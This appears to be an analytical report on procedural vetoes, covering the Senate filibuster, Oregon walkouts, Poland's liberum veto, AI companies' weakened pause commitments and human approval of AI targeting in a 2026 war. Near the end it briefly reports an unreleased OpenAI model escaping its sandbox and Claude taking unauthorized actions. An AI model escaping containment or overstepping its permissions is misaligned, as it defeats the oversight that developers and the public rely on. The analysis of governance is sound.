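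It is less clear that the legislative filibuster increases the power of the senators who have saved it. A senator can use the threat of delay to win changes to a bill, and abolition would weaken that threat. But if 51 votes were enough, a majority leader with a narrow majority would need almost every moderate in the party. Manchin and Sinema would probably have been more powerful in such a Senate, and so would Collins and Lisa Murkowski, who rejected abolition in July 2026. Their opposition seems to come more from conviction, or fear of what others would pass, than from a desire to protect their own leverage. Such a desire doesn't explain the 2025 change on group confirmations either, because Republicans gave up their own power to slow down a nominee by refusing consent.

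### Votes that senators would rather avoid

A veto can also protect the majority from its own supporters. If a bill cannot get 60 votes, senators can endorse it because their voters want it, without having to pass it or answer for its effects. Similarly, a senator who doubts a judicial nominee can let a colleague's blue slip block the nomination. National Review suggested that few if any Republicans would vote to end blue slips in a secret ballot, and that some of Trump's conservative allies privately "appreciate the cover" that Grassley and Thune provide.

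This fits Cramer's account of colleagues who oppose abolition but let four or five others take the blame. Those colleagues want protection from Trump, however, and may still support the elections bill. Neither Cramer's remark nor the article provides evidence that some of the bill's public supporters hope it fails, which would be needed to show that the filibuster also protects them from the bill. The explanation also can't account for Curtis, Murkowski and Tillis, who opposed Trump openly.

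The filibuster probably gives majority senators less useful political cover on nominations than on legislation. The majority usually wants its president's nominees to succeed, and a vote for an obscure official seldom hurts a senator much at home. Majorities may have removed the veto over nominees more readily because they had less use for that cover, but it could equally be because they badly wanted the nominees confirmed. Outside observers can't easily separate the two explanations.

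### Bills that have no other route

A president can't appoint a lifetime judge without the Senate, so a blocked judgeship stays empty. Trump tried interim appointments for some U.S. attorneys, and they ended up in court. When a filibuster blocks legislation, the majority can still pass tax and spending bills through budget reconciliation, and a president can do some things by executive order, so a party can usually enact part of its program in another form. The filibuster against legislation has therefore hindered majorities less than its effect on any single bill suggests.

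The bills that produced the most pressure fit this pattern. Democrats wanted an exception in 2022 for a voting rights bill, and Trump wanted abolition in 2026 for a bill on citizenship and identification. Neither party could use reconciliation, because election rules have little to do with the budget, and each believed that its bill would affect its chances in later elections. The filibuster survived both attempts without other routes to relieve the pressure, because two Democrats refused to change it in 2022 and too many Republicans refused in 2026. It will be most at risk when a party controls the presidency and both chambers, badly wants a bill of this kind, and has more votes to spare than either party had then. Democrats could be in that position in 2029.

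## Whether new rules or further hardball can restore restraint

No Senate majority has restored a veto over nominees that an earlier majority removed. A party that wants to restore restraint can hold back on its own and hope the other party follows, retaliate to deter the next breach, take the disputed power away from both parties, or write the broken norm into law.

### Holding back alone

One party's restraint works only if the other party responds in kind before the first party's supporters lose patience. Like generous tit-for-tat, it invites exploitation. After Republican legislators moved to take powers from incoming Democratic governors in 2018, a Niskanen Center commentary warned that if Democrats showed restraint, the new practices would become norms that hurt them in elections. It also warned that retaliation could wreck the remaining norms. It advised Democrats to combine the disputes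 in several states into one story and take it to voters in 2020, since voters rarely care about a single procedural fight.

Party leaders can make restraint more popular. In several experiments, *Electoral Dynamics of Constitutional Hardball* found that cues from party leaders reduced support for hardball among their own voters. But leaders may not want to give such cues if voters also punish compromise.

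An abolished veto is harder to bring back. When Republicans took over the Senate in 2015, restoring the 60-vote threshold for judges would have made little difference to them at first, since they could already block President Obama's nominees with their majority. But it would have given Democrats a veto over the next Republican president's nominees.

### Retaliating to deter

Retaliation is more likely to deter if opponents have a lot to lose and can see what would end it. Mueller (2020) argued that breaking rules in response to a breach usually erodes the whole system faster, but thought the United States in 2020 was a rare exception. The political scientist David Bateman was more doubtful in Democracy Paradox's *Robert Lieberman, Kenneth Roberts, and David Bateman on Democratic Resilience* (2022). He said that if a friend picks up the ball and runs with it during a soccer game, you can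 do the same, but that won't get your friend to start playing soccer again.

In 2025, California voters approved a new congressional map in retaliation for the Texas map. It expires after the 2030 elections, when the state's independent commission takes over redistricting again. The time limit makes it easier for California to stop retaliating, but the threat of retaliation did not deter Texas, and Republicans in Missouri and North Carolina redrew their own maps the same year.

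### Taking the power away from both parties

In *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball*, Pozen (2019) defines anti-hardball as measures that make hardball less likely from either side. He suggests thinking of them as the rules both parties would choose if neither knew which of them would hold power. For drawing election districts, they would probably choose a neutral commission. Voters in eighteen states can amend their constitutions without the legislature's help, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that voters may give a commission the job of drawing congressional districts.

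Pozen favors appointing a new Supreme Court justice every two years and moving each justice to a senior role after eighteen years. Presidents would then fill two seats per term, so a Senate majority would gain less from abandoning restraint and holding a seat open. A hostile Senate could still refuse to confirm anyone unless the law also provided for that.

A party that controls the presidency and the Senate has little reason to accept such a plan. Pozen thinks hardball, or a credible threat of it, may be the only way to get the plan adopted. If Democrats seemed ready to enlarge the Court, Republicans might agree to eighteen-year terms to prevent that. But Pozen considers enlarging the Court dangerous whatever the justification, and a party that admits it is only bargaining loses some of its leverage.

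Anti-hardball reforms can also favor one party. Pozen argues that making it easier to vote would reduce the opportunities for hardball over voter identification and polling places. At the time, it would also have helped Democrats, so he expected Republicans to fight it with every blocking tactic they had, including the filibuster.

### Writing the norm into law

Codification requires legislators to agree on what the norm is and to care enough to pass a law. Gould (2021), in *Codifying Constitutional Norms*, explains why this seldom happens. Before anyone breaks a norm, legislators have more urgent business. They proposed presidential term limits more than two hundred times before the Twenty-Second Amendment, but never had enough support until Franklin Roosevelt broke the two-term tradition. After a breach, the party that benefits from it can usually block the law. Codification is therefore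 most likely once the person who broke the norm has left and power has changed hands. Congress passed the amendment after Roosevelt died and Republicans won both chambers.

Gould thinks codification works better for precise rules than for vague standards. A two-term limit is fairly precise, although its drafters still had to decide how to count partial terms. The 2005 promise to filibuster judges only in "extraordinary circumstances" is a standard, and it seems hard to turn into a workable rule. When a rule is precise, though, officials may assume they are free to do whatever it doesn't mention.

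*Countering Illiberalism in Liberal Democracies* (Capoccia, 2026) discusses preventive legalization, in which a government turns informal practices into law before a likely violator takes office. To abandon those practices, the new government then has to break the law openly or change it, and either is more likely to provoke resistance than quietly dropping a custom.

### Why the Senate can't bind itself

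Gould imagines a Senate rule specifying when a Supreme Court nominee must get a hearing, which would have clarified whether Republicans owed Merrick Garland one in 2016. A determined majority could have broken or repealed the rule, but Gould expects that some senators who would breach a norm would hesitate to break a written rule. The 2013 vote to get around the cloture rule by precedent offers only modest support for this, since three Democrats voted against it and the other 52 members of their caucus voted for it.

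The same problem affects any solution the Senate could adopt by itself, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules. If a simple majority can reinterpret the cloture rule, it can also reinterpret a rule that guarantees hearings or protects the filibuster. Putting Senate procedure in a statute doesn't help much, because Congress generally treats such provisions as rules that either chamber may change for itself. A constitutional amendment would bind the Senate, but it needs approval from two-thirds of each chamber and three-quarters of the states. Gould counts only one constitutional norm that Americans have ever codified by amendment.

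Eighteen-year terms for justices would be harder to undo, if the courts accepted that an ordinary law could create them. A Senate majority could not repeal that law without the House and, usually, the president.

### Changes that begin after a future election

A reform that takes effect only after a future election can create some of the ignorance that Pozen's test requires. Suppose a party gains G from abolishing a veto when it has the majority and loses L when it is in the minority. If the party thinks it will have the majority with probability h when the change takes effect, it values the change at hG − (1−h)L.

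Delaying a rule change until after an election helps the parties agree only if the result is hard to predict. If each party thinks it has an even chance of winning, both value abolishing the veto at (G−L)/2. With illustrative values of G = 4 and L = 6, abolition is worth −1 to each, so both would keep the veto. With the values reversed, both would abolish it. If everyone instead expects one party to win with probability 0.7, the first pair of values makes abolition worth 1 to that party and −3 to the other, so they disagree again.

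The Twenty-Second Amendment was made less personal by exempting Harry Truman, the president at the time. Democrats could try something similar in 2027 by voting for a change to the legislative filibuster that takes effect in January 2029. They would lose little by waiting, since President Trump can veto their bills until then. But with 56 seats they would have an early advantage in the contest for the next Senate majority, so Republicans might not see the delay as neutral. The majority elected in 2028 would also know exactly whom the change helped, and could cancel it with a simple majority.

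### Bateman's case for some hardball

In *Democracy-Reinforcing Hardball*, Bateman argues that people who want to stop democratic decline but reject hardball make their own reforms less feasible. He defines hardball as legal and constitutional changes intended to favor one party, but argues that some of these changes might stabilize democracy in the long run.

In the 2022 interview, Bateman said that norms matter less than the values they protect. Breaking a norm can be justified if it sustains those values, but nobody should do it casually. He also pointed to hardball that changes a procedure to take an issue out of party politics. These are tests of whether hardball is justified. Its success also depends on circumstances, which Bateman studies through three cases, listed by Capoccia as the United States after Reconstruction, Britain in the early twentieth century, and the French Fourth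 Republic.

British parties also fought in that period over a veto whose use had been limited by restraint. The House of Lords, an unelected and mostly hereditary chamber, could reject any bill but by custom did not reject budgets. In 1909 its Conservative majority rejected the Liberal government's budget. The Liberals stayed in power through two general elections in 1910, with the support of smaller parties, and King George V agreed to create hundreds of new Liberal lords if necessary. The Lords then gave in and accepted the Parliament Act of 1911, which let them delay most bills for about two years but no longer veto them.

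The threat worked partly because it was credible and the government made a specific demand that the Lords could meet. Voters had also had two chances to remove the government. The new limit applied under later governments of any party, although Conservatives lost more from it at first.

The examples from the other two countries are less encouraging. In 1951 France's centrist parties changed the election law so that allied parties with a combined majority in a district could take all its seats. This kept Communists and supporters of Charles de Gaulle from winning many seats, but the Fourth Republic still collapsed in 1958. In the United States, a filibuster blocked an 1890 bill to protect Black voters in the South. Republican leaders proposed a rule to cut off debate but could not hold their majority together to pass it. That failure supports Bateman's argument that avoiding hardball can do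 serious harm.

One objection is that each party will say its own hardball protects democracy. Democrats said they were protecting elections when they sought a filibuster exception in 2022, and Trump said the same when he sought to abolish the filibuster in 2026. The test in *Hardball vs. Beanball* helps somewhat because it depends on a tactic's effect, not its supporters' intentions. But the parties also disagree about how many eligible voters Trump's proof-of-citizenship bill would keep from voting.

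Capoccia describes a timing problem that strengthens the objection. When a threat to democracy first appears, the threat's opponents have the most ways to stop it but the least agreement that it is real. By the time the danger is clear, many of those options are gone. Hardball may therefore be most effective when the evidence that it is needed is weakest. A judgment from outside the dispute, such as an election, can help, though it takes time.

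### Oregon's walkouts

In Oregon, voters acted as the outside authority. Each legislative chamber needs two-thirds of its members present to do business, so 11 of the 30 senators can stop every vote by staying away. Democrats in the state House used this tactic in 2001, and Republicans used it repeatedly from 2019, when senators left the state to block a climate bill. In 2022 voters approved Measure 113, a state constitutional amendment that bars legislators with ten or more unexcused absences in a session from another term.

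Republican senators walked out again the next year to block bills on abortion and guns. OPB (2023), the state's public broadcaster, reports that the boycott lasted six weeks, raised doubts about whether the legislature could pass a budget, and left ten senators with enough absences to break the new rule. According to PBS (2024), the walkout ended only after Democrats made concessions on a bill about abortion and transgender health care and another about untraceable guns.

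The penalty may have failed to deter the senators because they thought it would not apply to them yet. Axios' *Oregon senators who walked out barred from reelection* (2024) quotes the amendment as banning them "for the term following the election after the member's current term is completed." Oregon holds elections in November, but terms end in January, so under a literal reading the ban would start only after the senators had served another full term.

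In February 2024 the Oregon Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the ban applied to the very next term. KLCC's *Oregon Supreme Court rules that Republican senators who walked out last year* (2024) notes that even the state's lawyers had found this reading hard to reconcile with the wording. The judges relied on what the ballot title and the voters' pamphlet had told voters. The case shows that an outside authority can settle a dispute without convincing the losers that it is neutral. Republicans called the court "Democrat-stacked," and East Oregonian's *Oregon Supreme Court bars Republican senators who participated in walkout from reelection* reports that a Democratic governor had appointed every justice who took part.

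The legislature completed its short 2024 session without another walkout, although the disqualified senators had little left to lose by staging one. The ban hurt them more than their party. OPB (2023) had predicted little change in the Senate's balance, since most of them came from safe Republican districts. In November 2024, the wife of one barred senator and the son of another won the seats those senators had to give up. But a Democrat won the Bend seat of the Republican leader, Tim Knopp. KTVZ's *Oregon Supreme Court rules 10 GOP state senators who staged long walkout* had reported about 10,000 more registered Democrats than Republicans in that district. The win gave Democrats 18 seats, the three-fifths they need to raise taxes without Republican votes.

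Measure 113 penalizes repeated use of the veto but doesn't remove it. The two-thirds requirement remains, and a senator can miss nine floor sessions without penalty, which could be enough to kill bills at the end of a session. The measure also created a new power to fight over, because the Senate president decides which absences to excuse. OPB reports that Senator Cedric Hayden was considering a lawsuit because he had not been excused from weekend sessions, when he attends church and looks after his children. Legislators can't repeal the penalty on their own, because any change to Oregon's constitution needs voters' approval.

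### The liberum veto in Poland-Lithuania

In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, the liberum veto, or "free veto," let a single deputy end a session of the Sejm, the parliament of nobles. The Sejm approved its laws together at the end of a session, so one objection could also undo everything it had already agreed on. For a long time, deputies rarely pushed an objection that far. Other deputies bargained with a lone objector or pressed him to give way.

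This restraint began to fail in 1652, when Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Lithuania, refused to let the Sejm sit beyond its six-week limit. The presiding officer accepted his objection, and the session ended without passing any laws. Later deputies went further. In 1669 one ended a session early, and in 1688 the Sejm broke up before it had elected a presiding officer.

By the usual count, about a third of the roughly 150 Sejms held between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Failures became more common over time. Under King Augustus II, who came to the throne in 1697, only 8 of 18 sessions passed laws. Under his son Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one session did. Some sessions failed without a formal veto because deputies used up the time.

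A veto that any one person can use requires restraint from everyone. If a Sejm had 170 deputies and each independently had a 1 percent chance of breaking it up, the chance that nobody would is 0.99 to the power of 170, or about 18 percent. Deputies did not act independently, since many served powerful nobles, but anyone who wanted to stop the Sejm needed only one of them.

Foreign governments took advantage of this. France and Brandenburg paid deputies to break up sessions in the seventeenth century, and Russia and Prussia did so in the eighteenth. When the Sejm could not pass laws, it could not raise taxes for a larger army. In 1720 Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve the Commonwealth's constitution, including the veto.

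An ordinary Sejm could not abolish the veto, because any deputy could veto the attempt. Many nobles also valued it as a guarantee of their freedom and equality. But nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league for a particular purpose, because a Sejm held under a confederation decided by majority vote. Reformers used this method to limit the veto in 1764, but when they tried to go further in 1766, Russia and Prussia made them back down. In 1768, with Russian troops in the country, the Sejm declared the veto a permanent law for major matters of state, and Catherine the Great of Russia guaranteed it.

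The reformers got another chance when Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1787. A confederated Sejm met the following year and abolished the veto in the constitution of May 3, 1791. The constitution's supporters also used hardball, holding the vote early, while many opponents were still away after Easter. In 1792 Polish opponents of the constitution formed a rival confederation with Russian backing, and Russia invaded. Russia and Prussia took more of the Commonwealth's territory in 1793 and divided the rest with Austria in 1795.

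Oregon's voters wanted a working legislature and could penalize walkouts without the consent of the senators who used them. The Sejm, by contrast, was influenced by foreign powers that wanted it to be ineffective. Its deputies could abuse the liberum veto for 139 years without losing it because it was so hard to remove. U.S. senators who overuse the filibuster run a greater risk of losing it, because a simple majority can abolish it.

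## AI developers' promises to pause as a test of voluntary restraint

Companies that build advanced AI have also created vetoes that they could lawfully remove. Several have promised to stop training a model or hold back its release if it becomes dangerous before they have adequate safeguards. Such a promise is even easier to abandon than the filibuster, because the company can withdraw it without anyone else's vote.

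By July 2026, outside reviewers had concluded that Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind had each weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Yet later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI held back some training and releases, and both asked for limits that would also apply to their competitors.

### How a promise to pause works

Most of these promises belong to a longer document, a safety framework, and work roughly like this:

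1. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it would need for a model that has it.
2. It tests new models for that capability.
3. If a model has the capability and the safeguards are ready, work continues.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer stops training the model or keeps it from the public until they are.

The last step gives the company's safety process a procedural veto. This veto is norm-based, meaning it rests on custom or a voluntary promise and those it constrains could lawfully remove it. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary safety policy" and keeps a separate document to comply with California's frontier AI law and other regulations. It can therefore withdraw a promise in the voluntary policy as long as it still meets its legal duties.

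The people who can invoke a pause at an AI company and the people who can abandon the promise work for the same employer, whereas senators who use the filibuster and senators who could abolish it belong to rival parties. Overuse is therefore a smaller danger than it is with the filibuster, and the promise depends mostly on the company choosing not to abandon it. Staff, customers and the public may object if it does, but none of them can block the decision the way 41 senators can block a bill. The company is under pressure to drop the promise because competitors may pull ahead while it pauses.

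### Anthropic's promise and its exception

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how the policy changed. Anthropic had told the public that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. That implied it would pause if it could not put those measures in place.

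Anthropic's restrictions had a narrow exception from the start. The company might loosen them in an "extreme emergency," for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it.

In the second version, published in 2024, Anthropic widened the exception. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The exception could now apply to an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards, whereas the first version required a bad actor on the brink of causing a catastrophe.

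The wider exception matters because it was most likely to apply when a rival was close behind or already ahead, which is also when a developer loses most by pausing. The exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards, including those against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. But it turned several stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including a level of security meant to stop hostile governments from stealing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy.

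| Version | Anthropic's commitment | How competitors' conduct affects it |
|---|---|---|
| First (2023) | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | May loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| Second (2024) | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (2026) | Keep existing safeguards, with no commitment to pause | Adds stronger safeguards if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |

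Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

The company's other reason was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model was dangerous, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The argument is candid but hard to check, because outsiders cannot easily tell an honest finding that a model is below the threshold from a convenient one.

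Anthropic also changed a threshold for models that can do AI research. Previously, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Once a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic commits only to pursuing the relevant goals in a published plan.

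The biggest difference from the old policy is who has to move first. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if others did not match them, much as tit-for-tat opens by cooperating. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them when others do. If every developer followed the new approach, each might be willing to respond to the others but have nothing to respond to. Anthropic reduced this problem by promising to try to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, provided the cost is similar, but a competitor still has to introduce those safeguards first.

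### What Anthropic added, and GovAI's assessment

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and in them the company explains why it decided to go ahead. Anthropic could thus announce that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high while continuing its own work. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must approve the report.

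Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and other safety work. The company says that missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but that they are not hard commitments.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later accepted it. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more information instead, which they think was best. They also value the Risk Reports because no other leading company explained its decisions about internal models in a structured way.

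Their main worry is that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, such a release would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report in which the company calls the risk too high and then justifies a release will probably not have the same effect. They add that the company still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress, and that outside review of its reports is required only in narrow circumstances. Other developers might copy the weaker promises without copying the reports.

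Williams and Freund were less troubled than some critics because they had never thought a pause likely. On its own, this argument for dropping the promise seems too generous to me, since a promise can restrain even a company that would sometimes break it.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied their safeguards to their rivals' conduct too. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

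Google DeepMind's clause, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, is looser than OpenAI's and does not set out similar conditions. The company treats some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and says its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

Each clause is reasonable by itself, because a company gains little safety by restricting a capability that anyone can get elsewhere. Together, though, the clauses let one careless developer give all the others grounds to relax. An AI company has many competitors to watch, and the least careful matters most, whereas each party in the Senate had only one opponent.

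In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published ratings of nine developers. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts." Anthropic still got the highest grade, a C+.

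The seven reviewers relied largely on public documents, and several were already prominent critics of the industry. Their finding is only about what companies promised, and a company can weaken a promise about future models without weakening its current protections, as Anthropic did. The finding also does not establish that the other three companies copied Anthropic, since all four faced the same competitors.

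### Employees ask for a way to slow down

That same month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

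The statement had 1,386 signatures by September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Leaders of competing projects were therefore saying publicly that they might want to slow down together. They asked for the means to slow down, but they did not promise to do so or call for an immediate pause.

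### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work.

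Neither company waited for an agreement with its rivals, so their restraint was not wholly conditional on what rivals did. But both were responding to accidents, and an escaped model can embarrass or harm its developer whatever competitors do, so both had their own reasons to stop. The pauses are weaker evidence of what a company would do if a model worked well, made money and mainly endangered other people.

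Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the changes of pace a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was meanwhile discussing with staff whether to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach.

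### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no accident had prompted it to. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argued that developers needed to slow down. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights, and Amodei said it would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

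Amodei described a six-week delay as very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so most of the six weeks was not lost.

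Judging by those estimates, the company seems to have given up less than the headline implied. The delay may still have been worthwhile, because better security could matter a great deal even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. Lifland expected more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If developers kept to such a wait throughout the coming acceleration, they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

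Outsiders also have difficulty telling how much of a pause is real. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of their training. Another replied that employees would probably expose a false announcement. Anthropic has also begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which should make deception harder to sustain.

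### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost," and that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

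OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure the limits a week earlier. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is a model's average error in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(each token, given the text before it)

N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models have losses below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Pachocki expected major new capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, but he did not propose that range as the first limit.

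Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' loss per token hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 800. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,250, their losses are 0.8 and 0.64, and the second model appears to have passed a limit that the first has not reached. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, raised this problem because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would solve it.

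Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published Anthropic's own loss figures, "responding in kind," and offered to work on shared measures. He also warned that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback on their performance. A limit on loss could therefore push companies to put more effort into that stage.

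Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated from models with downloadable weights that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, though the leading companies' models may not follow the same pattern.

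### When a sincere company would slow down

The companies may have made their promises in good faith. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post gave the example of a company that believes AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if the company stays in the lead, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival takes the lead. Such a company could see stopping alone as a mistake even if it thought the race was dangerous.

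Suppose the company also believes that the chance would be 90 percent if everyone slowed down, and let q be the probability that its rivals will slow down if it does. Slowing down then gives a chance of 90q + 60(1−q) percent, which matches or beats the 80 percent from staying in the lead only if q is at least 2/3. A company that sincerely prefers a joint slowdown would therefore still refuse to begin one if it thought its rivals were only 50 percent likely to join.

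The company's opinion of those rivals matters as much as its opinion of the danger. If it thought AI had a 75 percent chance of turning out well under their leadership, it would need a q of only 1/3. But every company can believe it is the most careful, and they cannot all be right. The companies could keep the race going without any of them wanting it, like the Senate parties that each thought they were only retaliating.

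Amodei hopes that companies can improve one another's conduct by example, because good safety practices attract employees and customers. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company has to stay near the front to set this example, and so encourages others to race too. The record partly supports both. Many developers adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and several later weakened the part that would have burdened them most.

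Reciprocity has worked better for sharing information. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors, and Kaplan published Anthropic's twelve days later. Each company could immediately see what the other had done, and neither had to stop work. A company that matches a rival's pause takes a larger risk and knows much less about what the rival is doing.

Williams and Freund argued in March that if collective action was really the obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay partly met that criticism by proposing federal legislation to slow the most dangerous kinds of development. But even if all American companies agreed to slow down, they could not do so for long unless Chinese developers did too. Amodei estimated that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small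 would take many years and probably an international agreement.

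## How far the Senate's experience applies to human vetoes over AI

Three kinds of human veto over AI differ mainly in who could remove them. One is a company's promise to pause its AI work, which the company can withdraw itself. The other two can work as procedural vetoes. A person may have to approve an AI system's decision before anyone acts on it, and a government may be able to hold back a model that a company wants to release.

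| Veto | Who uses it | Who could lawfully remove it | Main cost of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause | The developer | The developer | Rivals may pull ahead |
| Approval of an AI system's decisions | An employee, official or officer | The organization they work for, unless a law requires approval | Slower decisions |
| Power to hold back a model | A government | The president, if it rests on executive action; otherwise the legislature | The country's own developers lose time |

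### Human approval in military targeting

In the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyzes satellite, drone and intelligence data to identify possible targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials said that such systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

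A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. We can't infer from that rate how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared some of them before the war. Ten minutes of review per target would have kept seven people busy around the clock, while three hours per target would have taken 125. Human review was therefore possible at that pace, but thorough review would have required many more people.

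On the first day, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 123 children. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed and the military had not adequately updated its record of it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review also blamed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates their account, since they described AI as one cause among several. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

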